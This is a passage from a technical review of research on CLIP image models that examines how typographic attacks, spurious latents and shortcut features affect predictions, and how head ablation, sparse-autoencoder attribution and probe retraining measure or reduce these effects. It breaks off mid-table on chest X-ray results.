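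They then looked for the attention heads that carry the word from the patches to the class token. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, how much of the class token's attention to the patches fell on the text. They went through the heads from highest score to lowest, adding each one to a set if ablating it along with those already chosen raised accuracy on the attacked ImageNet-100. They stopped when clean accuracy would have fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The final sets contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

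Ablating a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero and leaving the patch tokens unchanged. No part of the network is replaced with an approximation, so there is no reconstruction error. However, the ablation removes everything the head writes to the class token, including any information about objects.

The ImageNet-100 results can be used to directly calculate the share of the attack's effect that removing the latents undoes. The intact accuracies below are derived from the changes that Hufe and colleagues report.

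| CLIP model | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, heads ablated | Share of damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.36% | 46.94% | 66.84% | 73% |
| ViT-L | 79.76% | 51.90% | 72.22% | 73% |
| ViT-H | 83.74% | 54.08% | 75.34% | 72% |
| ViT-G | 83.24% | 46.70% | 68.76% | 60% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.06% | 61.90% | 78.64% | 72% |

The model that the attack had hurt most gained the most accuracy, 22.06 points, even though it recovered the smallest share of what it had lost. The remaining damage may come from text that reaches the class token through other heads, or from the word covering part of the object. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose slightly in ViT-B and fell by less than one point in every other model. The largest loss on any clean dataset was 1.74 points, for ViT-L on aircraft types.

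Hufe and colleagues also varied how much the class token attended to itself in the selected heads. The attack weakened as the token attended more to itself and took less information from the patches, and strengthened as it attended more to the patches. This is better causal evidence than clamping a latent at 150, because the attention weights stay between 0 and 1, as they do in normal operation.

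### What the agreement shows

Latent removal and head ablation act in different places, and both reduce the effect of the attack while lowering clean accuracy on ImageNet or ImageNet-100 by less than a point. This supports the conclusions that CLIP's predictions depend on written text when it conflicts with the object, and that much of this dependence can be removed without harming ordinary object recognition. The gain from removing latents is also unlikely to be a side effect of the dictionary, since head ablation produces similar gains without one.

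The agreement doesn't show that the 495 latents carry the information that the selected heads write. An experimenter could test this by ablating the heads and checking whether the latents stop responding to text, or by checking whether both methods correct the same images. Comparing the sizes of the gains isn't enough, because the two studies used different models. Hufe and colleagues' ViT-B gained 12.0 points on RTA-100, 14.6 on PAINT and 31.1 on the third set, compared with 6, 4 and 25 from removing the latents in Joseph and colleagues' ViT-B/32. The first model cuts images into smaller patches and may read small writing differently.

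The two studies are also not fully independent. Lorenz Hufe and Wojciech Samek co-authored both, and both studies used ImageNet-100 images with added words to choose what to remove. If these synthetic words differ systematically from real writing, both methods could share the resulting error.

### Larger models and random directions

Two 2026 papers from one group test head-based defences on five CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The first, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaces the trained dictionary with random directions. For each head in the last fifth of the layers, it draws 16 random vectors per dimension of the head's output. It scores each vector by how much extra attention to a text patch would push the head's output along it, compared with extra attention to other patches. It then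 averages each head's scores and selects the heads at least one standard deviation above the average for their layer. In those heads, it makes the class token attend only to itself.

On ImageNet-100 pictures with text added by an image-editing model, removing the latents for written text raised the average accuracy of the five models from 57.7% to 77.0%. With ViT-B/16, the share of pictures that CLIP labelled with the written word fell from 33.0% to 7.1%, while the share it labelled correctly rose from 54.6% to 74.2%. The share given other wrong labels rose by about 6 points, as expected from a model that gets about a quarter of clean pictures wrong.

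Relative to the average clean accuracy of 81.5%, the method recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost to the attack. This figure is less reliable than those for Hufe and colleagues because the clean pictures come from a different release of ImageNet-100, and the editing model changed about 16% of the average picture, not only the pixels under the text.

In ViT-H/14, ablating just four heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%, and ablating 15 raised it to 76.3%. Ablating 24 gave no further gain.

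The second paper, on label-free localization, trained a sparse dictionary for each head and used it only to choose heads. The intervention was the same, so reconstruction error could affect the choice of heads but not the edited activation. When heads were chosen by the dictionary's text score, accuracy on the edited pictures averaged 76.7%, about the same as with random directions. Liu and colleagues also ranked heads by their gradients, without a dictionary. This ranking matched the heads' measured effects better than the dictionary's text score did, with rank correlations of 0.65 against 0.57 on ViT-B/16 and 0.40 against 0.35 on ViT-H/14. A dictionary therefore seems unnecessary for finding these heads when the experimenter can add text to pictures.

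The researchers scored each latent by how similar its top pictures were to one another, reasoning that pictures grouped only by their writing would otherwise have little in common. This score helped more when they had no added text to work with. It gave the best ranking on ViT-B/16, with a correlation of 0.71.

This paper also includes a random control, which the latent ablation lacks. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each the same size as the set selected by similarity score. The table shows the change in accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images, in percentage points.

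| CLIP model | Selected heads | Random heads, mean | Random heads, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

Removing the selected heads recovered more accuracy under attack than removing any of the random sets, but on the largest model the difference was only 0.2 points. Some random sets recovered more than 10 points, possibly because they included a few of the heads that read text. A gain under attack is therefore weak evidence by itself that the experimenter has found the right components. Accuracy on clean pictures distinguishes the selected heads from random sets more clearly. Removing random sets lowered it by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, depending on the model, while removing the selected heads lowered it by at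 most 3.3.

Liu and colleagues suggest that steering with SAEs, without analyzing heads, has the same maximum performance as Defense-Prefix. The evidence for this is thin, since it rests on Joseph and colleagues' results for one layer of one model, and Liu and colleagues didn't run that method themselves because of problems with code availability.

### What the selected heads respond to

The selected heads may respond to the look of writing more than to words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of the heads hardly changed on ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98 with the original ranking) and changed somewhat more on ViT-H/14 (0.79). On ViT-B/16, a blank or solid border in place of the text predicted the heads' effects almost as well as real words did, so some of that model's "text" heads may respond to anything along the edge of a picture.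 On ViT-H/14, borders without text predicted the effects poorly, so the label "text" fits that model's heads better.

The evidence is weaker for chat models that use an image encoder of this kind. Because these models read the patch tokens, protecting the class token isn't enough, so both papers set the selected heads' entire output to zero. In the training-free paper, average accuracy on questions about attacked pictures rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 points across seven models, though the paper calls the gains substantial. The label-free paper compared the selected heads with a random set from the same layers in only one model family. The random set did about as well on two of three levels of difficulty, and on the hardest questions the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166.

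## Tracing zero-shot scores back to unexpected latents

The experiments on backgrounds, hair colour and written text each started from a feature that the researchers already suspected. Dreyer and colleagues instead estimated how much each latent contributed to a picture's similarity to a class text, and looked for large contributions that made no sense for the class. This can reveal dependences that nobody thought to test. They found more than 220 cases, but these don't show what share of CLIP's spurious latents affects its predictions.

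The models were public versions of CLIP, ranging in size from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 and trained on datasets such as LAION and DataComp, so the results may differ for OpenAI's original weights.

### Activation times gradient

Let y be the cosine similarity between a picture's vector and the text vector t of a class. The attribution score of latent j is an estimate of how much y would fall if the latent's activation went to zero:

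Rⱼ = y − y(with aⱼ = 0) ≈ aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

The gradient ∂y/∂aⱼ is the rate at which y changes when the activation aⱼ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the whole activation assumes that this rate stays the same as the activation falls to zero. The result is a first-order estimate, which would be exact if y were linear in aⱼ.

Language model researchers use the same estimate, which they call attribution patching, because exact ablation takes so much computation. In PatchSAE, about 149 latents are active on each of 197 tokens, so ablating each one at each token would take about 29,000 partial runs of the model per picture. A single backward pass gives all the estimates. At CLIP's last layer, the exact effects are easy to compute, since at most 64 latents are active on the class token and only the normalisation and the projection follow.

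### The score at CLIP's last layer

Dreyer and colleagues derive a formula for the score at the last layer. A shorter derivation gives the same result. The layer normalisation subtracts the mean of x's coordinates, divides by the length of the result, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Dreyer and colleagues leave out the constant, assuming that it is small. The division only changes the vector's length, which cosine similarity ignores. The remaining steps, including the projection W, form one linear map M. The image vector is then, up to its length,

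u = Mx = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + Mb + Mε(x), where uᵢ = Mvᵢ

and the similarity is y = (u · t) / ‖u‖, since t has length 1. Raising aⱼ slightly changes both the numerator, at the rate uⱼ · t, and the length of u, at the rate (uⱼ · u) / ‖u‖. The quotient rule combines the two, and multiplying by aⱼ gives

Rⱼ = (aⱼ‖uⱼ‖ / ‖u‖) × [cos(uⱼ, t) − y cos(uⱼ, u)]

The factor in front is the latent's strength on this picture relative to the whole image vector. The first term in the brackets measures how closely the latent's direction matches the text's. The second corrects for the change in the image vector's length. A latent that points the same way as the rest of the vector lengthens it, and dividing by the greater length cancels part of the gain.

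The first term on its own is the Logit Lens score, which comes from a technique for reading a language model's intermediate activations as if they were its output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) applied a similar idea to CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They split the image vector into a sum of contributions from patches, layers and attention heads, and used CLIP's text vectors to interpret the parts.

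The Logit Lens score of an SAE latent is the similarity CLIP would give if the activation contained only that latent, with no constant and no reconstruction error. The score is the same for every image, even those where the latent is off, and it doesn't account for how the latent overlaps with everything else that is active.

Three invented latents show the difference this makes. The picture's similarity to the text is 0.25 in each case.

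| Latent | Strength | Logit Lens, cos(uⱼ, t) | Overlap, cos(uⱼ, u) | Attribution score | Exact fall in y when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.070 | +0.101 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.011 | +0.011 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.030 | −0.014 |

A and B have the same Logit Lens score, although ablating A lowers the similarity nine times as much as ablating B. C has a positive Logit Lens score because it points slightly towards the text. But it points less towards the text than the image as a whole does, so removing it raises the similarity. The estimate is accurate for the weak latent and 30% too low for the strong one, so it is least reliable for the latents with the largest effects.

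Under this formula, the scores of all the latents, the constant and the reconstruction error must add up to zero, because multiplying all the terms in u by the same positive number doesn't change the cosine. A latent's score is therefore not its share of the prediction. The reconstruction error also has a score, but Dreyer and colleagues don't report it.

The score also concerns a single class text, whereas a zero-shot prediction depends on the gap between two. Subtracting the scores for classes 1 and 2 gives

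(aⱼ‖uⱼ‖ / ‖u‖) × [cos(uⱼ, t₁) − cos(uⱼ, t₂) − (y₁ − y₂) cos(uⱼ, u)]

When the two classes are nearly tied, y₁ − y₂ is close to zero and the correction almost disappears. Activation multiplied by the difference in Logit Lens scores is then a good approximation, and the main defect of the Logit Lens is omitting the activation. The difference matters because a latent for feathers may have a high score for "hen" without helping to decide between "hen" and "duck".

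### Deletion and insertion tests

To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues ablated latents in CLIP ViT-L/14 on 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 pictures per class and the class name as the text. They ranked each picture's latents by importance, set the top ten to zero one after another, and recorded the similarity to the correct class after each step. They summarised the test by the area under the resulting curve, which is smaller when the ranking is better because the important latents are removed earlier. In the insertion test they started with every latent at zero and restored them in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

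They ran the deletion test with a separate ranking for each picture, and again with one ranking per class, based on average scores over the class's 50 pictures. They then tested the class ranking on those same pictures, which gives an advantage to any method that uses them. The table gives approximate deletion scores across both versions. The plots show similarity in per cent, so a score of 25 means an average similarity of about 0.25.

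| Ranking | What it uses | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | the attribution score above | about 17 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients averaged over 10 steps | about 17 |
| Activation × Logit Lens | strength and direction, no correction | about 17 |
| Logit Lens | direction only | 20 |
| Activation alone | strength only | 19 to 21 |
| Random order of the active latents | nothing | 25 to 26 |

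Most of the improvement over a random ordering of latents comes from using both strength and direction. The correction term adds little on deletion. On insertion, activation times Logit Lens often did worse than the gradient methods, perhaps because a latent's direction and its overlap with the others matter more when only a few latents are present. A random order scored about 10 on insertion, and the gradient methods scored more than 20.

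In the two largest models, when latents were ranked by activation alone, removing the most strongly active one did not lower the similarity as expected. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that some highly active latents contribute nothing to the output or even work against it. This ablation result is direct evidence that a strong activation doesn't show that CLIP uses a latent for a given prediction.

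Another variation averaged the scores over 500 random images instead of images of the class. Every ranking that relied on images became much worse, and the Logit Lens, which uses none, became the best. A latent's importance therefore depends on the images and the class, and an average over random images is a poor measure of it.

These tests actually ablate latents, and they support using the score to find latents that raise the similarity to the correct class. They are weaker evidence that the score explains predictions, because they measure similarity to one text and not how often CLIP's answer changed. They also measure almost the same quantity that the score estimates, so the gradient methods should do well as long as the first-order approximation is adequate. Ranking the latents by their exact individual effects would have shown how much room for improvement remained.

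The paper also leaves unclear whether its tests keep the reconstruction error, since it mentions only that latent activations go to zero. The derivation treats the error as one more term in the sum with a coefficient fixed at 1, so the attribution score estimates the effect of ablating latents while keeping the error. All the rankings have the same starting point either way, so the comparison between them is probably sound. The choice matters more for insertion, which starts from b + ε(x) if the error stays and from b alone if it doesn't.

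The loss Dreyer and colleagues used to train the SAE could make this difference large. It compares the original and reconstructed vectors after scaling both to length 1, so the reconstruction has to match the original's direction but not its length. If the reconstruction had exactly the right direction but were 20% too short, the error would be 0.2x, where x is the original activation, and switching off every latent would leave this scaled-down copy in place. The low insertion score of the random order suggests that little class information remained once all the latents were off, either because the test discarded the error or because the error carried little that matched the class text.

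### Strongly active latents with no matching label

Dreyer and colleagues used two searches to find latents that CLIP unexpectedly relies on. In one, they looked for latents with a high attribution score whose top pictures match none of the expected labels. They took these labels from the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with roughly 21,000 classes.

From the 30,000 latents of the ViT-L/14 dictionary, they kept the 17,455 that were active on at least 20 pictures. They measured how clear each latent's meaning was by how similar its top pictures were to one another. Most latents scored low. Latents that activated more strongly on their top pictures tended to have clearer meanings (correlation 0.75).

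The 17,455 latents received 5,363 different labels, an average of about three latents per label. Some of these latents may be near duplicates, which would weaken any test that ablates one latent at a time. However, a limited list of labels would also produce repeats.

The search then selected latents with an average activation above 3.0 on their top 20 pictures and a poor match to every label. These included latents for clip art, video game graphics, maps of US states, image captions, watermarks, the letter O and car logos.

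The experiment used activation in place of the attribution score, on the grounds that the score is proportional to activation and so strongly active latents are likely to matter for some text. This is a plausible way to shorten the list, but the deletion test had already found highly active latents that had no effect on the output. The search therefore shows that CLIP represents watermarks and captions, but not whether any class prediction depends on them. A poor match to the label list isn't evidence of a spurious feature either, since "clip art" can accurately describe a picture but isn't an ImageNet class.

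### Contributions far above the class norm

The other search does use the attribution score. Dreyer and colleagues ran it on CLIP ViT-B/16 with every fifth picture of the ImageNet training set, in these steps:

1. For each class, they computed every latent's attribution score on the class's own pictures (about 200), and from these the latent's mean score and standard deviation.
2. They collected pictures of other classes that CLIP nevertheless scored highly for this class. A picture qualified if its similarity to the class text was above the class's own mean minus 1.5 standard deviations.
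3. On those pictures, they flagged every latent whose score was more than 3 standard deviations above its mean for the class, provided that the latent was active at least 10 times.
4. They inspected the flagged latents by hand and sorted the problems they found into four kinds.

For example, when CLIP compares photographs of crane birds with the text "crane", a latent for building machinery contributes almost nothing to the similarity. On a photograph of a construction site, its contribution is far above the normal range for the class, so the search flags the latent.

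| Kind of failure | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | "crane", the bird or the machine | 76 |
| Compound nouns | "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Text in the image | a written word that matches the class name | 21 |
| Spurious correlations | an object or background that goes with the class | 57 |

Two thirds of the 232 cases come from the wording of the prompt and have little to do with shortcuts in the pictures. For example, if the prompt is just "crane", the machinery latent is legitimate evidence. The 21 cases of written text in the pictures fit the results on typographic attacks, except that nobody added the words to mislead CLIP.

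The threshold for a high score, 1.5 standard deviations below the class's mean similarity, is also fairly loose. If a class's similarities follow a bell curve, about 93% of its own pictures score above that threshold, so a picture of something else only has to outscore the lowest 7%. CLIP may still classify that picture correctly by giving it a higher similarity to its true class.

The 3-standard-deviation rule has a larger limitation for the study of spurious features. Suppose that a latent for water adds a fixed amount r to the score on a fraction p of the pictures of a class, and nothing on the rest. Its mean is pr and its standard deviation is r√(p(1 − p)). If it also adds r on a picture of another class, that picture lies

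√((1 − p) / p)

standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds 3 only if p is below 0.1. If 95% of a class's pictures show water, the result is 0.23, and the search won't flag the latent however much it misleads CLIP. The rule therefore tends to miss the standard kind of spurious feature, the one that accompanies most examples of the class. It would catch such a latent only where the contribution is much larger than it usually is for the class, for example because water fills the whole picture.

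At the other extreme, most latents are off on nearly all pictures of a given class, so their mean and standard deviation are close to zero and even a modest contribution counts as an outlier. Dreyer and colleagues note that the method assumes roughly normal scores or a large enough sample. A large sample makes the estimated mean more reliable, but it doesn't make the individual scores normal, so a score 3 standard deviations from the mean isn't necessarily rare. This is probably why they needed the manual step.

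That step depends on people correctly interpreting a latent from its pictures, which is hard. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested this on two other vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They gave a language model an explanation of a latent and two similar photographs, and asked which photograph activated the latent more, so guessing would be right half the time. With a written description based on the latent's top pictures, it was right 59% to 63% of the time on birds and cars, and 71% to 74% on ImageNet. Showing it the top pictures themselves raised these figures to 61% to 67% and 72% to 75%.

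Pictures on which the latent was inactive helped more, adding 4 to 7 points on birds and cars. Gu and colleagues also changed a latent's activation while keeping the reconstruction error, and decoded the result into an image to show the change. This added another point or two on birds and cars, but almost nothing on ImageNet once the inactive pictures were available. The photographs in each pair were deliberately hard to tell apart, so the figures probably overstate how hard it is to recognise a watermark or a construction crane. They are more worrying for the 57 spurious correlations, where the reviewer has to decide whether a latent responds to the object or to its surroundings.

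### Text prompts compared with trained classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues turned the failure cases into a test set. For each case, they used the pictures that strongly activated the flagged latent as distractors, and they added 50 artefacts that Neuhaus and colleagues had documented in ImageNet. They then used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well a classifier separates true pictures of the class from the distractors. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true picture scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor, so it is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. They also measured how well each classifier separates the class from ordinary pictures of other classes.

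Zero-shot classification, with short or more detailed prompts, was more robust to the spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on the image vectors of the ImageNet test set. The trained classifiers were more robust to ambiguous words and to text in the image. Larger CLIP models did better on both measures.

This pattern has a natural explanation. A trained classifier learns what "crane" means in ImageNet from pictures of birds, so the word's other meaning can't mislead it. It also picks up the dataset's shortcuts, such as typical backgrounds, which have less influence on a text vector learned from web captions.

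However, the way the distractors were chosen favours this result. The search looked for pictures that the text prompts scored too highly, so text prompts start at a disadvantage on everything it found, and their poor results on ambiguity and written words are less surprising. The 50 artefacts added to the spurious correlations are specific to ImageNet, and a classifier fitted to ImageNet is the kind most likely to have learned them. Dreyer and colleagues don't make clear whether the 57 spurious cases include these 50. If they do, the search itself found only seven, and the comparison on spurious correlations mostly measures how well each classifier resists shortcuts that were already known. But they say the procedure revealed over 220 cases, which suggests that it found all 57, since the total without the 50 would be 182.

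The prompt experiments give evidence about the causes. The table shows the change in AUC against distractors relative to the short class name, with standard errors.

| Change to the prompt | Ambiguous words | Compound nouns | Text in the image | Spurious correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates such as "an image of a ..." | +0.020 ± 0.032 | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.063 ± 0.033 | −0.002 ± 0.011 |
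| Longer class description | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | −0.001 ± 0.011 |
| Both | +0.151 ± 0.028 | +0.055 ± 0.021 | +0.117 ± 0.033 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Longer descriptions help with ambiguous words because they specify the intended meaning. For written text, Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt matches a short printed word less closely. Better prompts didn't reduce the effect of spurious correlations, and the standard errors are small enough to rule out an improvement much above 0.02. So the dependence on these features doesn't come from vague wording, and reducing it would require changing the image vector or using a different text direction.

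### Why the 220 cases don't give a share

The failure cases show that some latents with no proper connection to a class raise CLIP's similarity to it on unaltered photographs. The clamping experiments couldn't show this because the experimenters set the activations themselves. But we can't estimate from these cases what fraction of spurious latents affect CLIP's scores.

Dividing the 232 cases by the 17,455 analysed latents gives a meaningless 1.3%, because the cases come from ViT-B/16 and the latents belong to ViT-L/14. A case is also a combination of a latent and a class, so one latent for printed text could account for several cases. And, as with the count of steerable latents, most of the 17,455 latents have nothing to do with spurious features.

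Restricting the denominator to spurious latents wouldn't be enough either, because the search only kept latents with unusually high attribution scores. By that criterion, 100% of the 232 latents matter by construction. The list leaves out spurious latents that CLIP represents but doesn't use, as well as those that contribute to most pictures of a class. Dreyer and colleagues also reviewed the flagged latents manually, and they don't report how many they inspected or rejected.

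The evidence that each flagged latent causes the high scores in its own case is also indirect. The AUC test shows that CLIP gives the distractors high scores, but it doesn't remove the latent to see whether the scores fall. The causal claim rests instead on the attribution scores, which the deletion tests support only on average and only for the class that a picture really shows. Ablating each flagged latent on its distractors, while keeping the reconstruction error, would settle the question with little extra work.

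*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer et al., 2026) combines attribution with intervention in a web-based tool that shows users which latents contributed to a prediction and lets them steer those latents for the same image. The paper studies the tool through interviews with eight experts who used it to debug CLIP. The tool helps users check one suspicious prediction at a time. Estimating the share of predictions that spurious latents drive would require listing those latents before looking at their scores, then measuring the exact effect of ablating each one.

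## Colour casts, source text and watermarks in linear probes

Dreyer and colleagues found that classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors were less robust to spurious correlations than text prompts. A linear probe learns its weights from one labelled dataset, so it can come to rely on any property that happens to accompany a class there. Researchers have documented this for red tints in skin photographs, logos on trucks and printed labels on X-rays. Their causal evidence comes mostly from editing pictures and retraining classifiers, not from ablating latents.

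### How a probe gains weight on a shortcut

For two classes, logistic regression gives picture i a probability pᵢ of belonging to class 1, which it computes from the score w · xᵢ plus a constant. Each training step changes the weights w in proportion to

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for pictures of class 1 and 0 for the others. If training starts with all weights at zero, every pᵢ is ½. With N pictures split equally between the classes, the sum is then (N/4)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes. The first step therefore moves w straight towards the difference between the class averages. If the harmless moles in a training set are redder on average than the melanomas, w immediately gains a component along the red direction. The names of the classes play no part in this.

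A linear probe usually puts some weight on the shortcut even if a legitimate feature would be enough, because training normally penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a latent for smooth borders and a latent for red tint always have the same activation in the training pictures, and their directions are orthogonal. A weight of 2 on the border latent alone gives the same scores as a weight of 1 on each, but the penalty is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Training therefore splits the weight, and the probe makes errors when the tint changes and the border doesn't.

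In a zero-shot classifier, the vector for "melanoma" has a component along the red direction only if the pictures and captions in the pre-training data linked melanoma with red. The classifier may therefore ignore the tint, but it can also inherit a shortcut from the captions, as with the watermarks below.

### Red tints in a melanoma probe

Dreyer and colleagues studied this problem in WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. They trained a linear probe on the model's image vectors for 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions from the ISIC 2019 dataset. They also trained an SAE on three ISIC datasets and computed which latents contributed most to the probe's output. Two of the most influential latents responded to a red or pink tint in the background, with mean relevance of 4.9% and 2.8%. Both pushed the probe towards "non-melanoma".

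To check this, they recoloured the test pictures. They multiplied the red value of every pixel by 1 − δ and cut off the result at the maximum brightness of 1. With δ = −1 this doubles the red, and with δ = 0.2 it removes a fifth of it. Doubling the red changed the accuracies as follows:

| Class | Original pictures | Red doubled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% | −20.6 |
| Non-melanoma | 68.1% | 82.8% | +14.7 |

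Recolouring moved accuracy in opposite directions for the two classes because the probe answered "non-melanoma" more often, as expected from the latents. If the recolouring had only made the pictures harder to classify, accuracy would probably have fallen for both classes. The average of the two accuracies fell by only about 3 points, from 74.3% to 71.4%.

However, the recolouring also changes the lesion, whose colour matters for diagnosis. If the skin has a red value of 0.8 and a dark mole has 0.3 (made-up values), doubling gives 1.0 (the maximum) and 0.6, so the mole also stands out less. Some of the lost melanoma accuracy may come from these changes to the lesion. Recolouring only the background would separate the two effects, and making the same change to the green or blue channel would show whether any strong colour shift moves the probe. Dreyer and colleagues report neither test.

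Redness isn't always a spurious feature, because some melanomas have little pigment and look pink or red. Dreyer and colleagues cite this type when they discuss the repaired probe. The study reports no zero-shot result on the same lesions, so it shows that training the probe gave weight to the tint, but not that zero-shot classification with text prompts would have been unaffected by it.

### Retraining the probe with random tints

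Dreyer and colleagues then tried to make the probe less sensitive to the tint. Among the non-melanoma pictures, they compared those where a red-tint latent had an activation above 2.5 with those where it was below 1.0. (The latent's mean activation was 1.17 and its standard deviation 0.65, so the upper threshold was about two standard deviations above the mean.) The difference between the two groups' average vectors gave a red direction, u. Using only non-melanoma pictures kept the difference between melanomas and non-melanomas out of u.

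During training, they replaced each image vector x with

x + α(p − 0.5)u

where p is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each picture, and α is 0.5. Each vector therefore moves by up to a quarter of u in either direction, and the movement has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

The random movement works like a penalty on one particular weight. It changes the score by α(p − 0.5)(w · u), which is zero on average and has variance α²(w · u)²/12. If the movement is small, the expected training loss for a picture rises by approximately

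q(1 − q) α² (w · u)² / 24

where q is the probability that the probe assigns to melanoma. The probe can avoid this cost only by reducing w · u, and the cost grows with α². This agrees with the experiments, in which larger values of α made the probe less sensitive to recolouring.

With the repaired probe, doubling the red lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points (± 2.0) instead of 20.6 (± 2.1). The encoder hadn't changed and still represents the tint, so the improvement must come from the probe's weights. Recolouring alone shows only that the whole system, from pixels to diagnosis, responds to red. Retraining the probe shows that about three quarters of the lost melanoma accuracy depended on how the probe weighted the image vector.

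Neither experiment shows that the two latents are responsible. In the repair, the SAE only sorted pictures into redder and less red ones, which a simple pixel measurement might have done equally well. The direction u also contains everything else that differs between the two groups, such as skin tone, lighting or the clinic's camera. After the repair, the red-tint latent counted towards melanoma instead of against it. This suggests that u isn't the same as the latent's decoder direction, because a penalty on a single weight would only shrink that weight towards zero.

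The repair could also have moved the probe's weight to other shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many methods, including ones designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts, reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased it on another. Dreyer and colleagues tested their repaired probe only against changes in red.

### Logos and faces in CLIP's image vectors

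*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for shortcuts in the encoder's output before training any probe. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues, and machine learning researchers use the name for models that are right for the wrong reasons. According to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from the team's Berlin research institute BIFOLD, the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

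Kauffmann and colleagues use BiLRP, a method that traces the dot product of two pictures' vectors back to pairs of image regions, to show which regions make the pictures similar. For CLIP, two pictures of garbage trucks were similar largely because of a printed logo in the lower left corner, and two pictures of people holding fish were similar because of the people's faces. They suggest that training on captions strengthens such features because text and faces help to match a picture to its caption.

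They then trained linear classifiers on two small ImageNet tasks, one with eight kinds of truck and one with 16 kinds of fish. The CLIP model was the ResNet-50 version, a convolutional network rather than a vision transformer. On 400 test pictures of trucks, the classifier scored 85.0%. Adding a logo like the one on the garbage truck photographs to every picture lowered its score to 80.5%, a loss of 18 correct pictures. Of its 78 errors, 43 (55.1%) were trucks mislabelled as garbage trucks. The same logo lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points for a supervised network and for two encoders trained without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

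The link between the logo and garbage trucks seems to come from ImageNet, where the two often appear together, and the probe learned it because CLIP represents printed text so clearly. In a typographic attack, by contrast, the added word names a wrong class and the text encoder links it to that class.

The evidence on faces is weaker. Kauffmann and colleagues used an object detector to find the fish pictures that contain people, then reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person predicted the kind of fish less well. CLIP's accuracy was 83.8% on this subset, compared with 86.5% on all the pictures, but it was lower still, at 82.5%, on the pictures without people. The supervised network showed the same pattern, with 84.2% on pictures with people, 86.2% on all pictures and 81.9% on those without people. The subgroup accuracies therefore don't show that faces mislead CLIP's probe more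 than they mislead the supervised network. The effect was clearer for Barlow Twins, whose accuracy fell from 83.1% on all pictures to 75.6% on those with people, but only to 81.1% on those without.

### Removing the encoder's text features

Kauffmann and colleagues also intervened inside CLIP. A convolutional network produces feature maps, which are grids that each record where one learned pattern occurs in the picture. The researchers removed the maps at an early layer that responded most to text, then measured the accuracy of truck classifiers built on the changed encoder.

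| Maps removed | Original pictures | Pictures with logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing one map recovered 3.3 of the 4.5 lost points, and removing five recovered all of them without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. Removing 20 also eliminated the logo's effect, but it made the classifier worse at recognising trucks. The maps that respond to text evidently also carry other information, as expected at an early layer, where the patterns are simple edges and textures.

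This is the closest the study comes to an ablation, though it involves no dictionary. It has two weaknesses as a causal test. Kauffmann and colleagues describe the classifiers as built on the changed encoder, which suggests that they retrained them after each removal. If so, the gain would reflect both the missing text features and the new classifier weights. They also don't report removing random maps as a control. This matters less here than usual, because general damage to the encoder would be unlikely to restore accuracy on pictures with a logo to its original level. But a random control would show whether the choice of maps mattered.

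### Hospital labels on X-rays

A medical example in the same study shows how a probe can learn a picture's source instead of its content. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using vectors from PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model adapted to radiology images. All 272 positive training pictures came from a GitHub collection with many contributors. Of the 2,720 negative pictures, 2,552 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had collected them before the pandemic, and only 168 came from GitHub.

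| Test pictures | Class-balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only (negatives) | 100% | 0% |

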